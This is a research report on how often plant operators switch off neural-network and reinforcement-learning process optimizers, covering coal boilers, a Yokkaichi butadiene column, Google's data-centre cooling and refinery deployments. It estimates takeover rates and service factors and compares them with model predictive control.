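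Many utilities gave up on optimizers for reasons unrelated to the settings the software chose. They had often bought it to meet the NOx limits of the 1990s without installing new burners. Later rules led many of them to install low-NOx burners or selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia to remove NOx from the exhaust gas. They then had less need of an optimizer. The new equipment also made the networks' predictions unreliable until someone recalibrated them, and some utilities decided that the supplier charged too much to do this. Some older units lacked the sensors or remotely adjustable dampers that an optimizer needs.

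Use also depended on individual engineers, as it did with MPC. The Tennessee Valley Authority completed a successful GNOCIS project on Kingston Unit 9, then stopped using the software after the engineer who championed it moved to another plant. Three plants owned by the power company Dynegy stopped using Ultramax for the same reason. At Ameren's Labadie station, by contrast, three engineers worked on plant performance, and all four units had used Pegasus software for more than four years.

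Cinergy installed Pegasus optimization software on virtually all its units above 160 megawatts, but operators turned the software off on a number of them. EPRI doesn't say how many or give Cinergy's particular reasons, but it lists complaints from across the industry. Operators and engineers thought optimizers increased slag (melted ash that sticks to the furnace), couldn't handle changes in the coal, or did no better than a smart operator. Some feared for their jobs. Operators also disliked the optimizers' frequent changes, especially during calibration, and didn't understand why they were needed.

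EPRI treats most of these complaints as misconceptions but acknowledges that a badly formulated optimization can increase slag and that a sudden, large change in coal requires recalibration. An operator who complained about either might have been right. Without plant records, nobody can tell how many switch-offs were mistakes.

The complaint about frequent changes is closest to the worry about opaque RL moves. EPRI recommends training, but also reports that engineers who knew more about power plants found it harder to accept that the optimizer had to keep changing conditions to learn. Someone who already knows good settings for a boiler can see exactly how much worse it runs during an experiment. Explaining the purpose may help, but the engineer could reasonably reply that the plant should not run experiments on a busy afternoon.

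### Time switched on at Baldwin

The longest record of operators switching optimizers on and off comes from Dynegy's Baldwin station in Illinois. NeuCo installed closed-loop optimizers there in a project that began in 2004, and the US Department of Energy paid 45% of the cost. Two of the station's three units, each 585 megawatts, burn coal in cyclones, which are barrel-shaped burners where the ash has to stay molten and drain away. The third unit, at 595 megawatts, has a more common design with burners that create a swirling fireball.

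Operators could turn each optimizer on or off with a master switch on the DCS, and could do the same for individual fuel and air biases. James and colleagues chart the status of the master switches over 1,450 days, along with the percentage of available biases that operators had enabled on each unit. They conclude that the optimizers were switched on for a greater share of the time on all three units, but they don't give that share as a percentage or in hours.

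The second chart comes close to showing effective use, because no bias counts as enabled while the master switch is off. But a low value would not necessarily mean operator distrust. The project connected more than 50 biases on each cyclone unit, and the station introduced them gradually to limit the risk to units that ran at high output most of the time. Many of the biases had not yet been used when the project ended.

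James and colleagues attribute the interruptions to technical causes. Most of the early problems, in 2005, came from not understanding the cyclones well enough. On Unit 3, tuning interrupted use in late 2006 while engineers coordinated the combustion optimizer with SootOpt, which decides when to clean soot from the boiler. SootOpt later ran on and off because the sensors that measured soot on the furnace walls had failed, and it ended up controlling only part of the boiler. Its screen could list the rules behind its current behaviour, but this did not make up for the failed sensors.

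NeuCo's report doesn't mention operators switching the optimizer off because they distrusted it. There may have been no such cases, or NeuCo may have left them out, since it was writing about its own product and had to repay the government from future sales. The operators' growing use of the optimizer is still informative, because they controlled the switches. Use grew after a change of strategy in December 2005, when the engineers aimed the optimizer more directly at keeping the cyclones stable and added expert rules. One set of rules responded when the slag began to flow poorly, before the problem became irreversible. Operators may have left the optimizer on more because it now protected them from trouble, or simply because NeuCo had fixed its early faults.

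### A two-year trial with a service factor

*Sustainable NOx emission reduction at a coal-fired power station* (Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues, 2019) has the best measurement of running time. The team ran a neural optimizer in closed loop for two years on a 490-megawatt unit. NOx fell by 22.5%, and the optimizer's service factor, the share of time it was in use, was 86% when the project ended.

A final figure can't show how quickly operators came to accept the optimizer. Tuttle and his co-authors report more than 80 manipulated variables (MVs) in *Long-Term Hybrid AI-Expert Combustion Optimization System*, a conference abstract on the same trial, but they don't say how many the operators left enabled.

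Tuttle and colleagues argue that earlier neural optimizers had mixed success because their models got worse over time and plants couldn't customize them. Their own system combined neural networks with expert logic that handled adverse conditions and followed the plant's established good practice. This logic cut over-temperature events by 87%. In the conference abstract, they attribute the service factor to high operator acceptance. They present the better temperature control as a further benefit of the system.

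*Combining AI and Real-World Knowledge for Continual Benefits*, a sponsored article by the supplier Taber International, describes what appears to be the same project and gives more detail on why operators accepted the system. The plant had already tried several ways to stop its boiler tubes overheating. Taber's team added a solution to the optimizer in less than a week, and high-temperature events fell by more than 88%. An assistant operations manager told Taber that the operators had seen good results and were willing to help improve the system because it made their lives easier. Although the article is an advertisement, this reason is plausible, and it doesn't involve explaining the networks' predictions. As at Baldwin, the engineers had given the optimizer a job that operators already cared about.

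The trial also had an unusual amount of help. It was probably part of a project at the Huntington plant in Utah. Rocky Mountain Power's *STEP Program Status Report* (2020) records $897,004 of spending on that project between 2017 and 2019. The plant's owner, PacifiCorp, assigned software updates and operator training to the University of Utah in its slides for the state regulator (PacifiCorp, 2016). Two of the trial paper's five authors worked for Griffin, the software's supplier. EPRI had found that optimizers often stopped when one engineer left, so a plant with a university team and a supplier on hand should do much better than average.

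The 86% may not have lasted. Powell, Fry and colleagues, in *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping*, point out that some coal units now change load much more often to make room for wind and solar power. They argue that optimizers like the one in the trial, which assume a steady boiler, must be updated to plan through these changes.

Two suppliers report even higher use. In *Why Neural Networks Are No-Brainers for Power Plants*, an article for General Electric, Kightlinger describes a 45-day test of NeuCo's software on two 730-megawatt units. The optimizer was in control 95% of the time, and NOx fell by 10%. At the Antelope Valley station in North Dakota, according to Power Magazine, the Siemens optimizer ran "almost continuously" on two units after March 2017, except during short periods of maintenance and repair. NOx fell by almost 20% at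 full load.

The 45-day test was too short to show the slow decline that affects MPC. The models were presumably recent, and the engineers were paying attention. The plant also had a strong reason to keep the optimizer on, even when an operator disliked a puzzling move, because the state regulator planned to cut the units' permitted output if they exceeded a 30-day NOx limit.

### How this compares with MPC

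The 86% from the two-year trial happens to equal the Shell survey's average for advanced process control, and the 95% is well above it. But Shell's figure was an average from a survey, while the boiler figures come from sites that someone chose to write about. If every optimizer still in use in 2005 had also run 86% of the time, the average across all the coal units that had ever installed one would have been only about 34%:

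0.40 × 0.86 = 0.34

EPRI's survival rate for boiler optimizers, 35–45%, is a fairer figure to compare with the estimate that companies eventually switch off about 65% of the MPC projects they don't maintain, which leaves 35% running. The MPC estimate covers the second and third years, whereas some boiler optimizers in EPRI's count were about ten years old, so neural optimizers may have lasted longer. Both numbers are too rough to settle this, but they make it unlikely that operators switched off neural networks at several times the rate of linear models.

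The boiler optimizers' task was also easier than many RL optimizers' will be. They made small corrections around settings that the DCS already supplied, so an operator could tolerate a strange move without putting the whole unit at risk. An RL optimizer that set a column's reflux and temperature setpoints directly could do more damage with a single bad move. But switching off a boiler optimizer caused the operator little trouble, because the DCS curves kept the unit running. Operators who would have to coordinate a column by hand have more reason to leave the controller on.

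Regulation both encouraged and discouraged the use of optimizers. NOx limits gave plants a reason to keep them running, but selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removed much of that reason at plants whose optimizers still worked. Most refinery and chemical optimizers earn money by saving energy or increasing output, and an operator who switches one off overnight doesn't usually risk a government penalty.

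Selective publication probably also makes the neural optimizers look more successful than they were. Most of the utilities EPRI contacted would discuss their experience only if EPRI kept their names out of the report. The detailed accounts, with named plants and percentages, therefore come mainly from suppliers and their partners, and the plants where operators gave up on the optimizers appear only as part of a total.

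## What have reinforcement-learning deployments reported about takeovers and running time?

Companies and researchers have run reinforcement-learning (RL) optimizers, or closely similar systems, on distillation columns, a gas plant, a factory heating network and data-centre cooling. Only one of these deployments has a reported count of takeovers. At a Japanese chemical plant, operators never took over from the optimizer during a 35-day test in 2022. This makes frequent takeovers on that column unlikely, but a rate of one every 12 days is still statistically compatible with the result. The companies' announcements give no service factor for any of the systems.

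### A column that needed attention every 15 minutes

The plant, in Yokkaichi, produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned it until April 2022, then sold the business to the oil company ENEOS, which renamed it ENEOS Materials. One of the plant's distillation columns separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Its liquid level has to stay steady, because swings can spoil the product. The column should also be heated with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

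Operators at ENEOS Materials adjusted two of the column's valves by hand about every 15 minutes because engineers had failed to automate them with the distributed control system or advanced process control (APC). Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company, described this in a talk at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Control Global reported the talk in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplies control systems. Sakura said the company chose the column for reinforcement learning because it needed so much attention, and did not want to replace PID loops or APC where they already worked well.

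This choice gave operators at Yokkaichi a strong reason to leave the optimizer on, because switching it off meant going back to adjusting the valves themselves, about 48 times in a 12-hour shift. When an operator switches off model predictive control (MPC), by contrast, the PID loops keep holding their last setpoints. The case therefore shows how operators treat an RL optimizer that relieves them of tedious work, but not how they would treat one that replaced a working MPC controller.

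### From the simulator to closed loop

Yokogawa supplied the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Yokogawa (2022) said in its announcement of the test that FKDPP changes the manipulated variables directly. On this column, these were the two valve positions, so there was no PID loop between the policy and the valves.

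The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and FKDPP learned by controlling the simulator. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports about 30 learning trials. Takamitsu Matsubara, who worked on the algorithm at the Nara institute, considers reward design the key to the method. The reward has to express how much steam a steadier level is worth, and engineers need to know the process well to decide that.

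The engineers then checked the policy against past plant data to see whether its control was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. With live data, they also asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Sakura, the team returned to training and refinement if the model's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

Under that rule, the policy had to pass a check on whether people could explain it, so the engineers had removed at least some puzzling behaviour before the policy controlled the column in the later test. Another plant that used the same algorithm without this check might see more takeovers. Sakura did not say how often the team rejected a model.

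The policy then ran in advisory mode for six months, while operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The arrangement also appears in 石油コンビナート等災害防止3省連絡会議's *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), an overview by three Japanese ministries of seven reliability assessments for industrial AI. According to the ministries, the algorithm learned from simulated data, engineers tested it on a year of real plant data, and operators judged from experience whether each proposal was reasonable.

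Advisory mode was probably easier to sustain at Yokkaichi than on the coal boilers, where operators would have had dozens of new values to consider. The Yokkaichi operators already set the two valves by hand, so entering the policy's values added little work. Sakura believes the long review helped them understand and trust the model. They could also compare each recommendation with what they would have done themselves.

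For closed-loop operation, the engineers put rule-based limits around the policy and left the DCS alarms and interlocks active. Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional operation. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes FKDPP as running on its own station, which exchanges data with the DCS. A lost connection could therefore end its control without an operator switching it off, as with MPC on a separate computer.

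### What 840 hours without a takeover can establish

The policy controlled the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said that there was no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa said slightly more loosely in 2022 that people only had to monitor the system and that "basically, no human intervention was required". That could allow for small interventions, such as changing a limit, that nobody would call a takeover.

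A count of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero, in the same way that a month without rain doesn't prove that it never rains. Suppose takeovers happen independently at a constant average rate *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is:

chance of no takeovers = *e*^(−*rT*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*e*^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3

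*r* ≈ 3 ÷ 840 hours, or one takeover every 280 hours

That is one every 12 days. If operators took over more often than this on average, a run of 840 hours without a takeover would happen less than 5% of the time. The table applies the same formula to other rates:

| Average time between takeovers | Expected takeovers in 840 hours | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 days | 19 | Less than one in a million |
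| 1 week | 5 | 0.7% |
| 12 days | 3 | 5% |
| 35 days | 1 | 37% |
| 8,000 hours (about a year of running) | 0.1 | 90% |

The first row shows roughly how often operators would have to switch off MPC, for six hours each time, to account for all the lost time at the Shell survey's average. The Yokkaichi test rules out a rate close to that on this column during those weeks. If operators there took over once every 280 hours, for six hours each time, they would take over about 29 times in 8,000 hours. The optimizer would lose 171 hours and still have a service factor of 98%.

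The last row shows a kind of downtime that the test would usually miss. A controller could also reach Shell's average of 86% by running perfectly for most of the year and then staying off for 47 days because of a broken instrument or an absent engineer. If such an outage began once a year, a 35-day test would miss it about nine times in ten. A short test therefore provides almost no information about outages of this kind, which the MPC record suggests account for much of the lost time.

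The calculation also depends on a constant takeover rate, which is doubtful for a new system. Operators might take over most often in the first weeks, while the optimizer's moves are unfamiliar, and the later rate would then be lower than the bound. Or they might take over more often once the engineers stop watching closely and the model becomes outdated, as happens with MPC. The companies were also attempting what they called a world first, so everyone at the plant had a reason to keep the run going.

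The bound also assumes that the companies chose the start and end dates of the count in advance. If they had picked the longest uninterrupted stretch afterwards, the count would have been zero no matter how often operators took over at other times. Neither Yokogawa nor Sakura explains how they chose the dates.

### The operators who phoned first

In an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous at first because it could operate the valves in ways they had not thought of.

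These calls are the most direct evidence so far that an RL optimizer's unfamiliar moves can make operators want to switch it off. Some operators were uneasy enough to call a colleague even after six months of advisory mode, and after the engineers had sent back behaviour they found hard to explain. The count of zero takeovers doesn't reflect this unease because it covers only what the operators did in the end.

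The interview does not include the answers the Yokkaichi operators received when they called their colleague. Nobody took over, so either the colleague advised them to wait or they decided to wait themselves. At the petrochemical company SECCO, operators turn APC off whenever they see trouble, without asking first. If the Yokkaichi operators had done the same, they would probably have taken over on some of the occasions when they called.

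If there were five calls, for example, and each had been a takeover, the rate would have been one a week, or about 48 in 8,000 hours. At six hours each, the takeovers would have reduced the service factor to about 96%. That is still high, but the column's record would no longer show zero takeovers, and the difference would be due to the plant's custom about who may decide.

A phone call also gave the operator the judgement of someone who knew the project, which a screen of explanations might not. The operators' confidence seems to have grown with experience. The team member said that they now feel comfortable leaving the valves to FKDPP, and another said that people can learn from moves they would never have thought of. The team's account suggests that operators came to accept the moves mainly by watching them work, although Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits.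 The interviews appear on the supplier's website, so they are unlikely to include anyone who remained unconvinced.

### Four years of routine use

After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the optimizer kept the level stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C over the seasons. It used 40% less steam than operators had used to maintain the level by hand. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the system. Sakura said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, "without model-related problems".

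The Yokkaichi optimizer has lasted impressively long for a new kind of controller, since practitioners' estimates suggest that MPC without maintenance loses most of its use within two or three years. But it could have run "without model-related problems" and still have been switched off often for other reasons. An operator might have stopped it because a level sensor failed, because the unit was starting up, or because he preferred to run the column himself. A controller that was off for 1,120 hours every year could fit the description.

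The plant's own records could settle the question. If ENEOS Materials had logged four years of 8,000 hours each and found no takeovers, the upper bound would fall from one every 280 hours to one every 10,700:

3 ÷ 32,000 hours ≈ 1 ÷ 10,700 hours

Even a log of 20 or 30 takeovers would be more useful than the 35-day result, because it would show whether takeovers became rarer as operators gained experience or more common as the plant changed.

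Yokogawa's two accounts differ on how much maintenance the model needed. In 2023, the company reported that the same model could remain in use after workers modified the plant during the shutdown, and Matsubara took this as evidence that it was robust. In the later interviews, Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version that used data from the first run and started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts may be true if the old model would have worked but the engineers improved it anyway. Changes to the plant are a main cause of decay in MPC, so a model that kept working after them without maintenance would have a real advantage. If engineers revised the model within two months, though, it received the kind of maintenance that also keeps MPC running.

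Staff were still refining the model at the time of the interviews, hoping to hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They expected this to reduce the operators' workload further, which implies that the column still took some of the operators' time. If a new model failed, staff planned to return to the current one, which an operator may find easier to accept than manual control.

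### Google's operators asked for closed loop

The idea of running the cooling at Google's data centres in closed loop came from operators' feedback. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators entered them by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without entering the settings themselves.

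The engineers responded with a closed-loop version that works much like BCOOLER. Every five minutes, neural networks predict the energy use of possible actions, and the system picks the best within the safety limits. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the plant then returns smoothly to its ordinary control rules. The system also switches back to those rules automatically if it breaks a safety constraint. Gamble and Gao do not report how often either happened.

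The data-center operators risked little by letting the software act, because the ordinary rules would keep the servers cool if the operators turned off AI control. An operator at Yokkaichi who stopped the optimizer had to do its work by hand. A safe fallback and the burden of manual work can both encourage operators to leave an optimizer on.

Google's engineers also restricted the optimizer to a narrower range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for safety and reliability. This resembles clamping, except that the engineers set the limits openly from the start and planned to widen them. Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months.

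Some of the system's moves surprised the operators. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, called it "amazing" that the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Anyone who works with cooling equipment can check that reasoning and see the result on the energy meter. Operators would find it harder to welcome a surprising move if its benefit appeared only days later or in another part of the plant.

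Whether Google's system counts as RL is disputed. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count it as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning" in their article, and the design they describe could fit either label. Rawat does count BCOOLER, whose developers published the details.

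Whether Google's system is labeled RL makes little difference to an operator, who faces the same obscure predictions either way. The label matters more for anyone counting precedents. Excluding the system would remove the best-known example from the evidence on RL and takeovers, although that example never included takeover figures.

### A trial in which the old rules did better

University researchers have published a much less favourable result. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial at the ETA Research Factory, a test facility of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The optimizer ran a heating network with a gas boiler, a storage tank, and two gas engines that produce both heat and electricity. In principle, the tank allows the factory to run the engines when electricity is expensive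 and store the heat for later.

Fixed rules normally control the network. The RL policy replaced them at the top level and made a decision every three minutes. It could turn the engines and the boiler off or run them at one of two temperature settings, and it could charge the tank, discharge it or leave it idle. With three options for each of four components, it had up to 81 possible combinations. The researchers blocked it from stopping an engine within three hours of starting it. Local controllers still handled the pumps and valves.

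The policy learned in a simulation that the researchers had calibrated with real measurements. Over a two-day check, the simulated electricity and gas totals were within 6% and 5% of the measured ones. They then compared the policy with the rules over 90 simulated days and three real ones:

| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
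| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO2 emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, RL cut costs by 18%. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than the rules, and the temperature shortfall was more than three times as large. Its only improvement was slightly lower emissions. Three days is a short test, and the tanks started at different temperatures each time, so a repeat could reverse the small difference in cost. The difference in temperature is harder to dismiss, because the network's main purpose is to supply heat at the required temperature.

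The policy also kept the storage tank permanently active, switched frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second engine. This made temperatures more stable but did not take advantage of changes in the electricity price. The researchers suggest several causes: the policy received no forecasts, its reward may not have encouraged long-term savings enough, and its training gave too little weight to future rewards.

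Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be less willing to accept a policy that operates so differently from the familiar rules, even if it performs well. Explaining single actions would not be enough to overcome this reluctance. Here, though, the policy performed worse than the rules on the measures operators would care about most. An operator who distrusted the constant charging and discharging and switched back to the rules would have saved money and kept the factory warmer.

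The automatic fallback could not replace that operator's judgement. It restores the rules when the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves a permitted range (45–85°C during production), and RL resumes automatically when the temperature returns to that range. The target at the top of the tank is 70°C, so the policy could miss it by several degrees for hours without triggering the fallback. The researchers do not report how many fallbacks occurred, and even zero takeovers in three days would have been compatible with an average rate of one a day.

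The comparison with Yokkaichi suggests that six months in advisory mode can reveal a gap between the simulation and the real plant before the policy has cost any money, because experienced operators reject a series of its recommendations. If the policy went straight into closed loop, the operators would discover the gap by having to take over.

### Larger plants, fewer figures

Yokogawa has since installed FKDPP on a larger scale at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated RL agents control acid gas removal. In this process, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then drives these two gases out of the solution. The companies trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases.

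In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced initial results: 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity, and "a significant decrease in operator manual intervention". The company gave no number for the decrease, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Even a figure for manual interventions would be difficult to interpret, because once the agents were installed, an intervention could be either a routine adjustment or a takeover from an agent. If operators used to make 100 manual adjustments a day and now make ten, their workload has fallen by 90%. But if all ten are takeovers, they are interrupting the optimizer every 2.4 hours on average. Aramco would need to report takeovers separately from adjustments elsewhere in the unit for readers to judge whether operators accept the agents.

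ENEOS, the parent company of ENEOS Materials, has a separate project at its Kawasaki refinery with the AI company Preferred Networks. The project's first system also controls a butadiene unit, so it is easy to confuse with the Yokkaichi case. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) reports a two-day trial. According to ENEOS (2023), the system began continuous operation in January 2023 and adjusts nine valves at once.

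A second system began continuous operation in January 2024 on a crude distillation unit, which makes the first separation of crude oil into products. ENEOS (2024) reports that the system monitors 24 key variables, uses as many as 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves. It is meant to keep the unit stable when the refinery switches crude oils, a kind of disturbance that often leads operators to switch off MPC. If operators left the system on through these changes, that would be strong evidence that they accept it. ENEOS has published charts of stable control during a change of crude, but no record of how often operators intervened.

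The company's descriptions of running time are similarly general. In a February 2024 progress report to a Japanese government council on industrial safety, ENEOS (2024) described the butadiene system as constantly in use. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both systems as being in regular operation. Both phrases suggest that the systems are more than demonstrations, but either could describe a controller with a service factor of 80%.

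The Kawasaki systems may not be RL. In 2021, the three ministries classified the ENEOS and Preferred Networks design as supervised regression, which learns from past data to predict results such as product quality and flow. They classified the Yokogawa and JSR system as RL. The Kawasaki design may have changed since, but as described in 2021 it is closer to the neural networks on coal boilers.

The designers required the system to indicate whether the plant was operating outside the range of its training data, a feature that would be useful in any optimizer. The warning would give an operator a good reason to take over, even without an explanation of any particular move. Analysts could also use it later to separate takeovers that followed a warning from those that did not.

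### What the published cases leave out

Most research on AI control for data centres has not reached real equipment. This is despite the large amounts of operating data that data centres record, which offline RL can learn from without experimenting on a live system. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of control methods, many of which used RL. Researchers had tested 18 of them only in simulation, and five on physical hardware or in a working facility. Ullah and colleagues worked from abstracts, so they may have misclassified a few, but the imbalance is large.

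A simulated study has no operator, so it can't record a takeover, and it may also miss the conditions that would cause one. Ullah and colleagues cite field research in which learned controllers performed worse when conditions changed, and in the ETA trial a policy lost its whole advantage on real equipment within three days. Live tests may not produce useful running times either. BCOOLER generally alternated daily with the ordinary rules, so the hours it was off mostly reflect the experiment's design.

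Withdrawn systems are the hardest to count because companies have more reason to announce that an optimizer has started than that it has stopped. Finding them would take a survey like EPRI's of boiler optimizers, in which researchers ask plants about systems they no longer run and record whether operators rejected them, the savings disappeared or an engineer left.

The deployments also allow only a limited comparison with MPC, because the optimizer replaced manual work or fixed rules wherever the companies and researchers describe the earlier control. None of those cases shows operators choosing between an RL optimizer and a well-maintained MPC controller that already did the same job.

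| Deployment and task | Prior control | Duration reported | Fallback | Takeovers reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi: level and heating of a butadiene column | Operators adjusting two valves by hand | 35-day test in 2022; more than four years of use | Conventional DCS operation, with manual valve adjustments | None in 840 hours; no count since | Yokogawa; ENEOS Materials, through Control Global |
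| Aramco, Fadhili: acid gas removal | Not described | Not given; announced in October 2025 | Not described; the existing DCS safety functions remain | "Significant decrease" in manual intervention, without a number | Yokogawa |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki: butadiene extraction (possibly not RL) | Manual operation | Continuous since January 2023 | Not described | No count | ENEOS |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki: crude distillation (possibly not RL) | Manual operation | Continuous since January 2024 | Not described | No count | ENEOS |
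| Google: data-centre cooling (RL status disputed) | Rules, with operators entering AI recommendations | Nine months of results by 2018 | On-site rules | No count | Gamble and Gao |
| ETA Research Factory: heating network | Fixed rules | Three days | Fixed rules, after which RL resumes automatically | No count | Lademann and colleagues |

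## What do suppliers' claims about use and acceptance establish?

Imubit, a Houston company, sells closed-loop reinforcement-learning (RL) optimizers, mostly to oil refineries, and says it has deployed more than 100 controllers. Its records could therefore help answer questions that data from a single column at Yokkaichi can't, but only fragments are public. Imubit has published figures of 80% use at one hydrocracker and more than 85% at one refinery, both close to the old averages for model predictive control (MPC). It hasn't published how many controllers plants later removed or why operators switched them off.

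### How Imubit's optimizer works

Imubit's engineers first build a simulator of the plant. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026) describes it as a neural network that learns cause and effect from years of plant records. It predicts what will happen next from the last hour or two of measurements. The engineers then use RL to train a controller on the simulator, with a reward based on profit or energy use. Travis Legrande of the refiner Big West Oil and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit write in the trade magazine PTQ (2025) that this training takes hundreds of thousands of simulations, including some of situations the plant has never been in.

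The trained controller typically sends new setpoints every few minutes, either to the plant's existing MPC or directly to the distributed control system (DCS). Buenemann explains in *Answers to common questions about closed-loop AI control* that the controller doesn't solve an optimization problem at each step, because the optimization happens in advance, during training. It is therefore closer to a policy network than to MPC or BCOOLER, which search for the best move at each step.

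Operators get more information than a bare policy network would give them. The screens in Imubit's *Operations Center* show the controller's limits, its projected moves and the predicted path of the process. Operators can change the limits within ranges that engineers set. According to Imubit's *Discover Your Plant's True Process Relationship*, separate software at the plant blocks any setpoint outside the limits on a manipulated variable (MV), while the controller learns to avoid breaking the limits on controlled variables (CVs) and to put those limits ahead of profit.

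Imubit also gives engineers a matrix of the gains the simulator has learned, which can vary with conditions. Buenemann's *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC* shows a gain for a catalytic cracker that changes sign as the unit goes from cracking the oil too little to cracking it too much. An engineer can check this sign change against chemistry, much as BCOOLER's engineers checked their networks. But the matrix describes how the simulator predicts the plant will respond, and doesn't fully explain why the controller made a particular move.

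Two features of the design could lead to more switch-offs. Imubit removes upsets, start-ups and shutdowns from the training data, leaving few or no examples of the situations in which operators typically turn off advanced control. Adding or removing a variable also requires Imubit to retrain the model, which can take up to four weeks. Engineers can make some variables optional in advance, but if an instrument fails unexpectedly, the controller turns itself off.

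### What a count of installations leaves out

*Answering the Important Questions* (Buenemann, 2024) reported more than 70 "live" applications in June 2024. PTQ reported more than 90 in refining in 2025, and Imubit's *Customers and results* now reports more than 100 controllers "deployed" worldwide. Live applications are presumably in use, but the count of deployed controllers may include every one Imubit ever installed. The growth shows that refiners keep buying the product, but the counts could have grown in the same way even if some refiners had stopped using it.

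Customer announcements are also weak evidence of use. Imubit's standard contract, the *Master Relationship Agreement*, commits customers to work on a press release within 90 days, subject to their approval of the text. The hydrocracker project took six months to reach closed loop, so a customer could announce the relationship before any operator had a chance to switch the controller off.

As with the MPC averages, an accurate figure for running time can mislead if it covers only the applications still in use. If a supplier installs 100 applications, plants remove 40 of them and the other 60 run 95% of the time, the supplier can truthfully report 95%, although the average for everything it installed is 57%. The lower figure also needs care. Some plants may have removed an application because they closed the unit it controlled, which says nothing about whether operators accepted it. And an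 application that ran well for three years before its removal was more useful than one that failed in its first month. The same 100 applications can produce four different answers:

| What the figure covers | Calculation | Uptime |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 applications still in use | Reported directly | 95% |
| All 100, today | 0.95 × 60 ÷ 100 | 57% |
| All except 15 removed because their units closed | 0.95 × 60 ÷ 85 | 67% |
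| All 100 over five years, if the 40 ran at 95% for three years before removal | 0.95 × (60 × 5 + 40 × 3) ÷ 500 | 80% |

A buyer who wants to know how likely an application is to last should look at the second and third rows. The fourth is better for estimating how much use plants got from the software. Calculating any of them requires the number of removals, which Imubit hasn't published.

### Big West Oil's operators

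Big West runs a 36,000-barrel-a-day refinery in North Salt Lake, Utah. Its debutaniser, a column that separates lighter products from gasoline, was too small and often flooded, which limited the catalytic cracker upstream. Operators would adjust one setting, wait a few hours to see the results and then adjust another. Imubit's controller continuously adjusted the two main settings together: the heat at the bottom and the temperature at the top. Legrande and McCloud report that the column improved within a day or two and that its throughput rose by 2%.

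The refinery chose this column first partly because its operators could easily follow the moves. They had doubted that the technology would work and worried that they would lose their jobs to it. Senior operators checked the model's predictions before it went into closed loop, and the others received training. Legrande and McCloud advise companies to build the deepest trust with operations staff, because those staff can "turn off the technology".

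This is useful evidence from a customer that opacity matters and that a plant can reduce it by starting small. But the operators also saw quick results on a column that had caused them constant trouble, so it is hard to tell how much their acceptance depended on understanding the controller's moves. Buenemann's 2024 article acknowledges that explanations get "trickier" with more complex control, so acceptance of a controller with two familiar MVs is weak evidence that operators would accept one with 20.

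Big West's operators did show some trust through their actions. They had kept the diesel's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, 5–10°F above the required minimum because of flooding and unreliable measurements. With live predictions and steadier control, they gradually lowered the target by about 4–5°F. If they had distrusted the predictions, they would probably have kept the larger margin. Trusting a prediction is easier than trusting a controller's moves, though, because operators can regularly check predictions against laboratory samples.

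The article reports "high application engagement" without a number. Buenemann gives one in a shorter account of the same refinery, writing that training the operators beforehand led to engagement "well beyond 85% goals". If engagement means the service factor, Big West roughly matched or beat the 86% average for advanced process control in the Shell survey. She doesn't define engagement or give the period, and the figure may combine several controllers.

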